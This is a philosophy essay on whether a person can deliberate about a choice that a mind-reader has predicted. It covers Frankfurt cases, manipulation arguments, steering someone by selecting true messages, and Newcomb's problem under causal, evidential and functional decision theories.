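Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, again ties deliberation to ignorance, but requires less ignorance than earlier accounts did. He doubts the view, held by Richard Taylor, Peter van Inwagen and others, that a person who deliberates must believe that nothing has yet determined her choice. On that view, determinists would contradict themselves whenever they deliberated. Kapitan imagines a hiker at a fork in the path. Asked whether anything will cause him to go left or right, the hiker says that he knows of nothing, and that as far as he can tell it is up to him.

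According to Kapitan, an option seems open to a person if she assumes two things: that she would take it if and only if she chose to, and that nothing she believes settles whether she will take it. He argues for the second condition with the example of Nadia, who goes into an ice cream shop. She would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to, but she believes that her dislike of the taste and her fear of a rash will cause her not to choose it, so she does not deliberate about it.

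A determinist can meet both conditions. She believes that something has already determined which job she will take, but she need not believe that it is A, or believe that it is B. Kapitan thinks his opponents also confuse lacking the belief that a choice is determined with believing that it is not determined. Deliberation may require the first, but only the second contradicts determinism.

He admits that people sometimes deliberate about things they have already decided. Mr Hawkins decides at ten o'clock to take his son bowling at three and asks his secretary to remind him. By 2:44 he has forgotten and starts wondering whether to play golf. His earlier decision and the belief that went with it are still in his mind, but he is not taking them into account. So a person's options need to be open only relative to what she takes herself to believe at the time.

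This is a much more plausible requirement than having no credences. It still implies that Ada could not deliberate once she believed the card, unless she forgot about it.

### Certain but not out of her hands

Hieronymi (2026), in the draft paper *Prediction and Decision*, rejects even that. She thinks philosophers have confused being certain of an outcome with the outcome being impervious to one's decisions. An outcome can be impervious without being certain, as when someone with a genetic condition has a 30 per cent chance of a fatal illness that nothing she does will change. It would be unreasonable for her to deliberate about whether to get ill, and she should plan around the risk. An outcome can also be certain without being impervious, as when you are certain that you will marry your partner because you are certain that you will decide to. It would be absurd to just wait for the wedding,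 since it still depends on your decision.

Hieronymi criticizes a view she traces to Kant. Kant held that science cannot know the activity of the rational will, and that when we act we must think of ourselves as free. Many later philosophers dropped his metaphysics but kept the idea of two standpoints. Ada is part of the world from the theoretical standpoint, and we can predict what she will do, while from the practical standpoint she decides what to do. On this view, the two standpoints cannot be combined, so while she is still making a choice, she must either put aside any prediction of it or leave the practical standpoint to be certain about it.

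The view has some merit, because knowing that you will do something is not the same as deciding to do it. In Hieronymi's example, neuroscientists put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, but her belief will not make her walk. For her to walk intentionally, they must make her decide to walk. Hieronymi explains the difference without appealing to standpoints. "Will I walk?" and "Shall I walk?" are different questions, and different reasons bear on them. Evidence that she will walk helps to answer the first. To answer the second, she needs a reason to walk, such as fresh air.

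A defender of the standpoints might say that someone who is certain she will marry her partner has already decided to. To rule this out, Hieronymi imagines someone thinking about adopting a child. A friend who knows her well is confident that she will adopt. She trusts the friend and says, "Yes, I know I will." But the decision is momentous, and she does not yet see the reasons as the friend expects her to. As she slowly comes to see them that way, she does not need to forget what the friend said. If anything, she becomes more confident that the friend was right.

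If Ada trusts the reader completely and learns at three o'clock that she will take B, she can still go through the reasons, much as a pupil who has read in the back of the book that 17 × 23 = 391 can still do the multiplication. The pupil really does the sum, and using the printed answer as a step would be cheating. Ada's position is similar, except that her choice will not exist until she makes it. So she can deliberate while certain of the result, and Ginet was wrong to think that nothing would be left for her to settle.

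Being certain of the forecast does not prevent Ada from deciding, but it may take away much of her motive for deliberating carefully. If she trusts both the reader and her own judgement, the forecast is evidence that B is the better job, so she may see little point in thinking hard about A. If she notices an advantage of A that she had missed, she already believes it won't change her mind. If A's advantages seemed serious, she might well start to doubt the forecast, but then she would no longer be certain of it.

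Hieronymi's second example is less persuasive. A woman who keeps skipping her morning walk pays the neuroscientists to make sure that she decides to walk every day at 7:30. One cold morning she decides to stay on the couch, though she is still confident that they will change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks she may as well go, and goes. The example shows that a person can be certain what she will decide right up to the moment she decides. But nothing she decides before 7:30 affects whether she walks. By Hieronymi's own test, the walk is impervious to her deliberation on the couch, so she could reasonably stop deliberating and get ready to go. The friend's forecast is different, because it comes true through the woman's own thinking about the child.

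The standpoints view is also easier to defend in a narrower form. Many people who think that deliberation excludes prediction apply this only to the choice a person is making now. They would let a whistle-blower rely on a forecast that her courage will hold next month. Hieronymi's examples of that sort therefore do not count against them, and her case against them depends mainly on the example of the friend. That case seems strong enough to show that Ada need not set the prediction aside. It does not show that the prediction can replace any of the reasons for taking B, and Hieronymi does not claim that it can.

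### Forecasts of what she would rather not do

So far the forecasts have been welcome, or at least harmless. Suppose instead that Ada has promised A that she will accept, thinks she should keep the promise, and hears from a reader she trusts that she will break it. She now has reason to accept, but also reason to expect that she won't.

Hieronymi thinks the best response is usually to look for a way to avoid the predicted failure. Ada could ring A immediately, before she weakens. If she succeeds, the forecast was wrong, so a reader that is always right must have foreseen that she would not ring or would not get through. If she finds no way to keep the promise, she could at least warn A now, so the company can look for someone else. Similarly, Professor Procrastinate, a familiar character in this debate, should refuse to review a book if he knows he would never write the review.

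In these cases, a prediction about one's own choice is a good reason for doing something, but it can also be an excuse. Hieronymi discusses Pierre, an example from Stephen White. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later, so he tells it now to impress some popular people. In another version, he tells it now because it would do his friend much more damage if it came out later. The prediction is the same in both versions, but only the first Pierre uses his weakness to get something he should have given up. White proposes a rule against this kind of opportunism. Hieronymi would say that Pierre's second-best plan should still respect the values he would act on if he could rely on himself.

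The claim that Ada cannot use a prediction as a reason is therefore too broad. The fact that she will probably break her promise is no reason to break it, as Joyce said, but it may be a very good reason to warn A.

### When only the reader knows

These arguments are about what Ada herself knows or expects. Those who deny that she can have credences about her own choice accept that other people can have them. The betting argument does not apply to a silent reader. Suppose a stranger offers the reader a ticket that pays 100 if Ada takes B. The reader cannot make her take B in order to win, so the price it would pay measures its credence. A perfect reader that predicted B would pay anything up to 100.

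Vavova thinks a bookmaker who treats someone's choice as purely a matter of numbers disrespects her agency, though she adds that this is not a problem in the way it would be if the person did it to herself. The complaint fits a reader that knows only how often people like Ada take jobs like B, but it fits less well if the reader follows Ada's reasoning and predicts B because it sees what she will find convincing. Hájek makes a similar point about ordinary onlookers, who may predict a person's choice by imagining themselves in her position.

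If Ada learns that there is a card but not what it says, she will believe that her choice is already written down. That belief does not settle whether she will choose A or B, so both are still open in Kapitan's sense, and she can deliberate as before. Her afternoon of thinking still matters, because the reader wrote "B" on the basis of how she would think. It would not matter if her choice would be the same whatever she thought. If she were someone who stopped thinking on hearing about the card, the reader would have had to predict what she would do then, which might have been to miss the deadline. To guess what the card says, she would have to work out which job she will find better, and so would have to compare the jobs anyway.

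## The mind-reader who could interfere, from 1969

So far the mind-reader has predicted Ada's choice and at most told her the forecast. Suppose instead that it wants her to take B, and would make her decide on B if it saw her about to decide on A. Suppose also that she has promised A she will accept, which gives the choice some moral weight. She breaks her promise and chooses B because she wants harder work, so the mind-reader never intervenes. When A's manager blames her, can she reply that she could not have kept her word?

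Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that people in this position have no such excuse. He rejected the principle of alternate possibilities, the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if he could have done something else. Hardly anyone doubted it at the time, and philosophers with opposing views of free will relied on it.

In Frankfurt's first example, Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts only from fear, he is not responsible for the act. But if he recognises that the threat would have moved him and still acts only on the reasons he already had, Frankfurt thought the threat does not excuse him. So coercion excuses people when it explains what they do, not simply because it leaves them no choice.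 A critic could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and suffer the penalty, so Frankfurt changed the example.

In the new version, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not intervene unless he has to. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If it becomes clear that Jones is going to decide on something else, Black will make him decide as Black wishes. He might use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain, and Frankfurt lets critics choose whichever method they think would leave Jones no alternative. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet everything happened as it would have without Black. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is fully responsible. In place of the old principle, he proposed that a person is not responsible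 if he acted *only* because he had no alternative. Neither Jones nor Ada acted only for that reason, so the new principle does not excuse them.

### What Black has to know

Black must know what Jones will decide before Jones decides. Frankfurt calls Black an excellent judge of such things and suggests in a footnote how he might tell. Jones has often faced the same two options, and his face has always twitched when he was about to choose one of them and never before he chose the other. So Black is a mind-reader too, though he needs only one reliable sign and no access to Jones's reasoning.

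Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet each argued that this sign ruins the example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) presents their objection as a dilemma. If the sign guarantees the decision, then something earlier determined what Jones would decide, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility have no reason to agree that he is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee it, Jones could still have decided the other way after Black saw the sign and relaxed. If the sign is right 99 times in 100, for example, then about once in every hundred times that Black relaxes, Jones will do what Black was trying to prevent.

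Frankfurt had said in the footnote that nothing need have determined the twitch itself. That is true, but it only moves the alternative earlier. Jones might have twitched differently, but he does not choose his twitches.

Each side accuses the other of assuming what it has to prove. In *Ginet's Argument against Frankfurt Cases*, Loutensock objects that Ginet assumes responsibility needs alternatives by making Jones's responsibility depend on whether the sign was preventable. But Frankfurt's defenders also need an example their opponents can accept without first giving up their own view of determinism.

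Derk Pereboom tried to describe a case in which nothing guarantees a person's choice, yet he could not have chosen otherwise. Joe is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if a moral reason occurred to him with a certain force. Such a reason might occur to him at any moment, and even then he might ignore it. Unknown to Joe, a neuroscientist has implanted a device that would make him choose to evade the tax if it sensed a moral reason of that force. None occurs to him, so he claims the deduction without the device intervening. He could not have chosen to pay, because the thought he needed would have set off the device. He could have had that thought, but it would not have led to his paying, so it is hard to see how that alternative could be what makes him blameworthy.

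Kane (2009), in *Libertarianism*, grants that Joe may be responsible and that Frankfurt's principle is false. People often act from a settled character and could not do otherwise at the time. But Kane argues that to be responsible for such acts, they must have helped to form that character through earlier "self-forming" choices, which were undetermined and could have gone either way for reasons of their own. His example is a businesswoman who sees an assault on her way to an important meeting and is torn between stopping to help and going on. Joe's choice is not self-forming, because if no moral reason occurs to him he is not torn, and if one does, the device takes the choice away from him.

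It seems to follow that if Black guarded all of Ada's decisions from childhood but never intervened, she would have no free will, even though her life and her every thought would be the same as they would have been without him. Many people will find that harder to believe than the principle Kane has given up.

Other philosophers do without the prior sign. *On Mele and Robb's Indeterministic Frankfurt-Style Case* (Ginet and Palmer 2010) discusses an example in which a second process in a person's brain will cause a certain decision at a certain moment unless he makes it on his own at that moment. David Hunt imagines a person in whose brain every neural pathway to a different decision happens to be blocked, though he never reaches a block. Critics reply that a brain with only one pathway open may simply be determined.

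In these examples, and in Joe's, nobody needs to know what the person will decide. The device in Joe's head detects a thought, while the blocked pathways work without detecting anything. If any of the examples works, the power to prevent other choices is enough to remove a person's alternatives, and foresight only lets Black intervene no sooner than he has to.

Philosophers have not settled whether any of these examples works. Widerker defended the old principle for years, but according to *Rescuing PAP from Widerker's Brain-Malfunction Case* (2015), he now thinks it is probably false. In *Three Recent Frankfurt Cases* (2014), Lockie disputes the example Widerker now relies on and two of Pereboom's.

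### Whether Jones really has no alternative

Kadri Vihvelin agrees with Frankfurt that responsibility is compatible with determinism, but she thinks the whole strategy is a mistake. In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, she argues that his stories should not change the mind of anyone who starts from the common-sense view. One defense of that view is that Black leaves Jones's general abilities intact. Jones still has the ability to make up his mind either way, just as a driver stranded miles from any car still knows how to drive. But when people ask whether Ada could have kept her promise, they usually mean whether she could have kept it that afternoon, with the mind-reader standing by.

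Others argue that Jones has a small alternative even then. Black could have made him do the act, in which case Jones would not have done it *on his own*. Fischer calls such possibilities "flickers of freedom" and thinks they are too slight to matter, because in the alternative Jones does nothing himself and is merely under Black's control.

The flicker looks more important if the person knows about Black. Harrison (2004), in *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Avoidable Blame*, observes that someone in such a case can know her situation and still be responsible. He suggests replacing the principle Frankfurt attacked with the principle that a person is to blame only if she could have avoided blame. If Ada knows that the reader will force her to take B, she can still try to keep her promise. She will fail, but A's manager should then blame the reader. But this works only if the reader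 waits until she has begun to try. If it acts on her first faint inclination, before she has done anything, she has no chance to clear herself.

### Responsibility without alternatives

Fischer (2012), in *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, also defends the version in which determinism is true. Jones always raises his left eyebrow before deciding to vote for the Democrat and his right before deciding to vote for the Republican. Black wants him to vote for the Democrat, sees the left eyebrow go up, and relaxes, because he knows that determinism is true. Fischer at first concludes only that if Jones is not responsible, his lack of alternatives is not the reason. He then argues separately that determinism does not take away responsibility in any other way.

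Widerker and Stewart Goetz replied in *Fischer against the Dilemma Defense* (2012) that nothing in this story removes Jones's alternative. Black has seen the left eyebrow, so he won't interfere if Jones begins to decide on the Republican. That leaves only the causal link between eyebrow and vote, and Black's certainty about the result. But the certainty shows only that Jones *will* choose the Democrat, not that he cannot avoid it. To show that, Fischer would need the consequence argument, with its premises that nobody can change the past or the laws of nature, but he had undertaken not to rely on it. This objection seems correct, and it also applies to Ada's silent reader. However certain the reader is, its certainty cannot make her choice any less avoidable than the facts it is based on already make it.

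Fischer's wider view, which does not depend on the eyebrow example, is that responsibility depends on the actual sequence of events that leads to an act, not on what else the person could have done. He and Ravizza give the example of Sally, who is learning to drive in a car with dual controls. She steers to the right, and her instructor, who would have steered the car right if she had not, does not intervene. Sally guides the car although she cannot make it go anywhere else. Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control, and they think it is all the control that responsibility requires. In ordinary life, people who guide what they do can usually also do something else, which would explain why the old principle seemed obvious.

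Hunt (2017) says Fischer applies this view to God's foreknowledge as well as to determinism. On Fischer's view, both would take away the freedom to do otherwise, but not the freedom worth caring about. Hunt agrees about God, because God's foreknowledge, like Black's idle device, doesn't explain what Jones does. He disagrees about determinism, because in a determined world, conditions that existed before Jones was born are enough to explain what Jones does.

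*The impertinence of Frankfurt-style argument* (Speak, 2007) supports the same distinction. Frankfurt's reasoning depends on the claim that Jones would have done the same even if he had been able to do otherwise. Speak argues that determinism would make this claim false of Jones as well as removing his alternatives. Removing determinism from Ada's afternoon would change how her reasons led her to B, whereas removing Black from the story would leave everything that moved Jones as it was.

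Linda Zagzebski has pointed out that Black would have interfered if Jones had been inclined otherwise, whereas a God who only foresees would not have interfered whatever Jones did. So Frankfurt's verdict might not carry over to foreknowledge. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on foreknowledge also gives Hunt's answer, that this difference makes foreknowledge a better counterexample to the old principle, because it needs no warning sign of what Jones will do and leaves him no flicker of an alternative.

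### Readers who design or alter people

Everyone who finds Jones responsible relies on the fact that Black did not interfere. Pereboom's best-known argument, from his 2001 book *Living Without Free Will*, starts with people who do interfere. Professor Plum kills Ms White for his own advantage. He is not acting on a compulsion, he endorses the desire he acts on, and he would have held back if the reasons against killing her had been different enough. In the first of four cases, neuroscientists directly manipulate his brain to produce the selfish reasoning that leads to the murder. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time. In the third, his selfishness comes from strict training at home and in the community, which he was too young to resist. In the fourth, Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world, and nobody planned the causes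 that made him selfish.

Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible when neuroscientists manipulate him, and that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make him responsible. If so, he is not responsible in the ordinary deterministic world either. Michael McKenna replied that one can start from the ordinary case and work backward. It is not obvious that the ordinary Plum lacks responsibility, so if nothing important changes between the cases, it is not obvious that the manipulated Plum lacks it.

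Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from 2006, needs only one act of interference. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the whole state of her deterministic world and all its laws, and she assembles a zygote atom by atom because she has worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up normally, reasons well, and does what Diana intended because he judges it best. The argument has two premises:

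1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not responsible for what he does.
2. Nothing relevant to responsibility distinguishes the origin of Ernie's zygote from that of any normal zygote in a deterministic world.

So nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything. Mele does not himself endorse the argument, but he takes it seriously.

Suppose a second goddess only watches. She sees an ordinary couple conceive a child whose zygote happens to be exactly like Ernie's, in surroundings exactly like his, and she calculates what the child will do in thirty years. She knows as much as Diana does, but the first premise has no counterpart for this child, because she did not produce his zygote and nobody chose its atoms for a purpose. An incompatibilist can still say that the child is not responsible because his world is deterministic, but that objection applies whether or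 not a goddess is watching.

The same is true of Plum. If a silent reader watches him in the ordinary deterministic world, his situation is still the one Pereboom described. Someone else makes the manipulated Plum reason selfishly, but no one does this to the watched Plum. Even if manipulation and determinism do not differ in any important way, that premise only lets us extend conclusions about manipulated people to people whose choices are determined, not to people who are merely watched.

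Diana could not have used Ernie for her purpose without knowing how he would turn out. If she had put the same atoms together with no idea what would follow, she would have made him without planning his act.

### A hundred true messages

Suppose there is no promise, and the reader neither designs Ada nor touches her brain. She is leaning towards B, and the reader wants her to take A. It could send her any one of a hundred true messages, and it knows what she would do after reading each. Ninety-seven would leave her with B, and the other three would lead her to take A. The reader sends one of those three, which says that an old friend whose judgement she trusts now works at A and finds the work hard and absorbing. Ada rings her friend to check, thinks for an hour, and accepts A.

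Each step in this seems sound. The message was true and relevant, and it influenced her through her own judgement. If her friend had been bored at A, she would have taken B. She wants to be someone who chooses harder work, so she would pass Frankfurt's test of having the will she wants. On Fischer's view she is responsible for taking A, which seems right. If taking A meant breaking a promise to someone else, having received a true message would be a poor excuse.

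The sixteenth-century theologian Luis de Molina described a more powerful reader of this kind. In his theory of middle knowledge, God knows what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation, and uses this knowledge in deciding what to create. Robert Adams objects that if such a truth about a person holds before God decides to create her, something prior to her act already rules out her doing otherwise. But Molina meant the choices to be free in the libertarian sense, so if his theory is coherent, steering someone in this way does not require determinism. Even if the theory is incoherent, a reader that was right about nearly every message could steer Ada nearly as well.

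The reader's advantage comes from being able to search. Suppose each message has a 3 per cent chance of being one that would bring Ada round to A, independently of the others. A stranger who sends one at random succeeds 3 per cent of the time. The reader succeeds if any of the hundred would work, and the chance of that is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

So Ada doesn't have to be gullible for this to work. Even if 97 per cent of messages would leave her unmoved, she will end up where the mind-reader wants about 95 per cent of the time. If each message had only a 1 per cent chance of moving her, the mind-reader would still succeed about 63 per cent of the time.

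We can see a problem with Ada's autonomy if we treat her and the reader as one process, though we would find nothing wrong by looking only at her thinking. If she had cared less about hard work and more about money, the reader would probably have found a true message about A's bonuses, and she would still have taken A. If the reader had wanted B, she would have taken B. So over a wide range of cases, the result depends on what the reader wants and hardly at all on what she cares about, although she responds to reasons every time. A good friend would instead send whatever mattered most to the decision, so if B were the better job for Ada, the message would favour B.

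A reasons-responsiveness theorist could therefore say that Ada governs her reply to the message but not her choice between the jobs, because whoever selected her evidence was not responding to her reasons for choosing. This goes further than Fischer and Ravizza, who look for responsiveness in the agent's own process. It also risks denying that people govern the choices they make under the influence of barristers, advertisers and parents, who select truths as well. A barrister's case is different, though, because he has an opponent and cannot know what effect each sentence will have, and because the jury knows which side he is on and can allow for it. If Ada knew how the reader had picked its message, she could still count her friend's opinion in favour of A. But she would realise that the reader could probably have found something to say for A even if B were much better, so she would not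 treat the message as a fair sample of the evidence.

John Christman suggested in 1991 that a person's desire is her own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. If Ada learned how the reader chose the message, she might be furious, or she might be grateful for a fact she would otherwise have missed. On a test like Christman's, she governed herself only if she would not have minded. That is plausible for most influences, but the reader knows what she would mind and can use only methods she would accept. A stricter test would require the reader to tell her, along with the message, that it wants her to take A and picked these words because they would work. Some messages would still work after this disclosure, just as some forecasts stay true after she has heard them. Her complaint would then be weaker, because she could allow for the reader's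 aim, but she still would not know what was in the other ninety-nine.

If the reader has its hundred forecasts but sends nothing, Ada takes B, as she would have without it. If someone without the forecasts sends her the same true message, she just gets news about a friend. She loses control over which job she takes only when the reader uses the forecasts to get the result it wants. The forecasts let it control her by telling her the truth, which is normally harmless. They also prevent it from ever speaking to her as innocently as a friend can. Whatever it says to her before five, it will know which job she will take as a result, and the most it can do for her is choose its words for some reason other than that result.

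## Choosing in front of a predictor, from 1969

A reader can also act on a forecast without saying anything to Ada or touching her brain, by rewarding or penalising her in advance for the choice it expects. The best-known example is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

Suppose Ada has two boxes in front of her. The small one holds $1,000, and the large one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the large box alone or take both. This morning the reader predicted what she would do. If it expected her to take only the large box, it put the million in. If it expected her to take both, or to leave the choice to chance by tossing a coin, it left the large box empty. Nothing she does now will change what is in the box. Ada knows all this, and she has enormous confidence in the reader. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What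 Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, note that Nozick did not put a number on that confidence.

Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, recounts how Nozick strengthened the case for each choice. To support taking only the large box, he supposes that everyone who did so before Ada became a millionaire, while those who took both boxes went home with $1,000. A bystander would give high odds that Ada will get only $1,000 if she takes both. To support taking both, he supposes that the back of the large box is glass and a friend of Ada's is sitting behind it. Whether the friend sees a million dollars or nothing, he hopes she will take both boxes, since she would then leave with $1,000 more, and Ada knows he hopes this.

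Nozick found that almost everyone thought the answer was obvious, but they split about evenly over what it was. Philosophers still disagree. *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0 per cent of them chose both boxes and 31.2 per cent chose one.

### Two ways to calculate

In evidential decision theory, Ada judges each option by how well things would probably turn out, given that she takes it. Let a be the reader's accuracy, and suppose it is the same for people who take one box and people who take both. The expected values are then

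one box: 1,000,000a

both boxes: 1,000a + 1,001,000(1 − a) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000a.

If the reader is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box yields $990,000 on average and taking both yields $11,000. If a is the reader's accuracy, taking one box yields more on average whenever 2,000,000a is more than 1,001,000, or a is more than 0.5005. The reader needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, so a friend who knew Ada fairly well could set up the same puzzle.

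Here a is the share of each kind of chooser that the reader predicts correctly. Isaac Levi pointed out that this can differ from the share of the reader's predictions that come true. Suppose the reader predicts that 990 of 1,000 people will take one box and 10 will take both, and nine-tenths of each group do as predicted. Then 108 people take both boxes, and 99 of them find the million. Craig replies that this can't happen in Nozick's story, because everyone who took both boxes got only $1,000.

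In causal decision theory, Ada judges each option by what it would bring about. Her choice cannot affect what is already in the box. If f is the probability that the large box is full, then

one box: 1,000,000f

both boxes: 1,000,000f + 1,000.

Both boxes are better by $1,000 whatever f is, and the reader's accuracy makes no difference to the comparison.

Nozick defended this kind of reasoning with a case that involves no predictor. A man knows that his father was one of two men, one of whom had a fatal hereditary disease that also makes people intellectually inclined. He slightly prefers an academic career to playing baseball. Choosing baseball would be evidence that he did not inherit the disease, but it would be absurd to choose it for that reason, since his choice has no effect on who his father was.

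A reader could even make money from people who choose by the news their choices would bring. In a case adapted from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), Ada has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. The reader, which is known to be honest, finds out whether the rumour is true. It then writes to her, asking for $1,000 and stating that either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she will not. It sends the letter only if this is true. An evidential reasoner pays, because paying would prove that her house is sound. But someone who would pay gets the letter only when her house is already sound, so she loses $1,000 and gains nothing. As with the hundred true messages, the reader gets what it wants without lying.

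The causal reasoner refuses to pay for the letter, but she usually gets only $1,000 from Newcomb's boxes. When David Lewis, who favoured taking both boxes, was asked why he was not rich if he was so clever, he answered that the riches were reserved for the irrational.

The two sides also disagree about what would have happened if Ada, who took one box and got her million, had taken both. Lewis thought she would have had $1,001,000, since on his account of such cases the million would still have been there and the reader would have been wrong. Terence Horgan replied that someone who is almost certain the reader is right should ignore possibilities in which it is wrong. By that rule, if Ada had taken both, the reader would have predicted it and left out the million. Horgan later conceded that the debate was a "hopeless stalemate", because Lewis's side can consistently reject his rule for choosing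 which possibilities to consider. Craig thinks Horgan conceded too much, but Craig's best argument is about God, who sees the choice itself, and few people on either side would take both boxes in front of a God like that.

### Whether the player has a choice

Some early writers answered that Ada has nothing to decide. In 1972 Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit wrote that such a being would be evidence that free choice is an illusion, though people would still have to behave as if it were real. Don Locke argued in 1978 that once an infallible predictor has made its prediction, the player can make no other choice. The novelist Isaac Asimov, a determinist, said he would take both boxes anyway. He expected to lose the million, but he wanted to cast a vote for free will. (The predictor would, of course, have foreseen the vote.)

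Locke's argument, like Pike's, assumes that the reader is infallible. It cannot be a general solution, because the puzzle also arises with a reader that is right only 51 per cent of the time.

The reply may have the explanation backwards even if the reader is infallible. James Cargile wrote that the player is free and "just cannot escape being 'seen' making his free choice". Craig agrees, for much the same reason as Origen. A reader that calculates her choice instead of seeing it is still right because of how she reasons. If the argument for both boxes were going to convince her, the reader would have predicted that this morning and left the large box empty. So she has no more reason to stop thinking here than she had with the sealed card.

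This does not settle which option Ada should take. The causal theorist can agree that the reader's prediction depends on how she reasons, and still point out that the reader made that prediction hours ago.

### One procedure in two places

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, begins from this dependence. If people on opposite sides of the world enter 6288 + 1048 into two calculators, both will show 7336. The calculators agree because they are working out the same sum, even though neither affects the other. Similarly, Ada's decision is the output of a procedure, and a reader with an accurate model of her works out what that output will be. So when she imagines deciding differently, she should imagine the reader's prediction being different too.

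The difference from causal decision theory is in what she imagines changing. Let V be the value of what she gets, E its expected value, and "do" the operation of setting something to a value and changing only what depends on it. She picks the option x that maximises

causal: E(V | do(my act = x))

functional: E(V | do(output of my procedure = x)).

Only her act and its effects change in the first calculation, while in the second the reader's prediction changes too, because it depends on the same procedure that produces her act. If the reader is 99 per cent accurate, she expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so she takes one, and she can do so without believing that anything travels backwards in time.

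The evidential theorist gets the same figures, but the two theories disagree about other correlations. A disease involves no prediction of what anyone will decide, so a functional reasoner would choose the academic career that Nozick's man prefers. She also would not pay the sender of the letter about termites.

How the reader arrived at its forecast makes no difference to an evidential reasoner, but it may determine what a functional reasoner should do. On the functional theory, if the reader followed Ada's reasoning about the boxes, its prediction depends on what she concludes, so she may have a reason to take one box. If it relied on some sign like Jones's twitch, and the sign would have been the same whatever she concluded, she should take both boxes, even if the reader predicts equally well this way.

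The theory's main difficulty is that a procedure's output is mathematically determined. When Ada asks what would happen if her procedure gave a different output, she is asking about something impossible, like what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, but they point out that mathematicians can reason about an unproved conjecture being false, even though its falsity may be impossible. This suggests that people can reason about impossible cases, but it doesn't show which answers are correct.

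### Boxes made of glass

The theories differ most sharply in a version by Gary Drescher in which both boxes are transparent. The reader fills the large box if and only if it predicts that Ada would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose Ada sees the million in the large box. A functional reasoner in her place leaves the $1,000, but causal and evidential reasoners take both boxes because they can see that they will get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.

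She does so because she is choosing how her procedure responds to a full box, and the reader has worked that out too. Suppose the reader is right 99 per cent of the time, and she would take both boxes if she found the large one empty. Her expected values are then

leave the $1,000 if the box is full: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

take both if the box is full: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

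The causal theorist objects that these averages include cases where the box is empty, and she can see that hers is full. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people who find this objection convincing will see an empty box 99 times out of 100. They also deny that the predictor is unfair to rational people, because it rewards people for what they would choose, and anyone can choose to leave the $1,000. It would be unfair if it rewarded people for using a particular decision theory, such as choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet.

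A causal theorist can accept all this and still recommend taking both. Under causal decision theory, if someone had offered Ada a way to bind herself before the reader made its prediction, she should have accepted. But it does not follow that she should give up $1,000 now that the prediction has been made. James Joyce and Simon Burgess accept that a rational person's plans and later choices can conflict in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory is a poor account of rationality if its followers would gladly abandon it.

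The causal theorist seems right that leaving the $1,000 does nothing to bring about the million Ada is looking at. But if the reader is never wrong, people disposed to follow the advice to take both boxes will never see the large one full, so they will never have the chance to use that advice.

### Ada or her copy

A reader might predict Ada's choice by scanning her brain and simulating her reasoning. Aaronson's solution to Newcomb's problem, in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, relies on this possibility. If the simulation is detailed enough, it contains someone who believes she is Ada, sees two boxes and wonders what to do. Ada cannot tell whether she is the original or the copy. If she is the copy, the reader has not filled the large box yet, and her choice will determine whether it does.

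On this argument even a causal theorist can take one box. Let s be Ada's credence that she is the copy, and suppose that the copy wants the original to have the money. If she is the copy, taking one box gains the original $1,000,000. If she is the original, taking one box costs her $1,000. So one box is better when

1,000,000s > 1,000(1 − s),

which means when s is more than 1/1001. She needs to think there is only about one chance in a thousand that she is the copy. Glass boxes do not help her find out, because the reader has to show the copy a full box to see what she would do.

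Commenters on Aaronson's lecture asked what the copy would find in the box, and one suggested that the reader could stop the simulation once it had its answer. The copy would then never get any money, so if she cared only about herself, she would have no reason to give up anything for the original. The argument also does not work for every reader. Astronomers predict eclipses without making another Moon, and a reader might find a shortcut that predicts Ada's choice without creating anyone who deliberates. If there is no shortcut, and if a simulated person can really think, then the reader can predict Ada's choice only by making someone go through her deliberation first.

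### What being readable can gain

Derek Parfit described a less exotic case in which a person can benefit from having her intentions read. Suppose Ada is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. The driver cannot make Ada pay but can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether someone is lying. Once Ada is safe, she gains nothing by paying, on either the causal or the evidential calculation. If she knows she will reason like this, she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave her in the desert.

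If we count dying as a loss of $1,000,000, someone who would pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990. Someone who would not pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, so the functional reasoner pays. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the same problem as the glass boxes, although many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. They suggest that gratitude may explain the difference, since refusing to pay betrays someone who has just saved your life.

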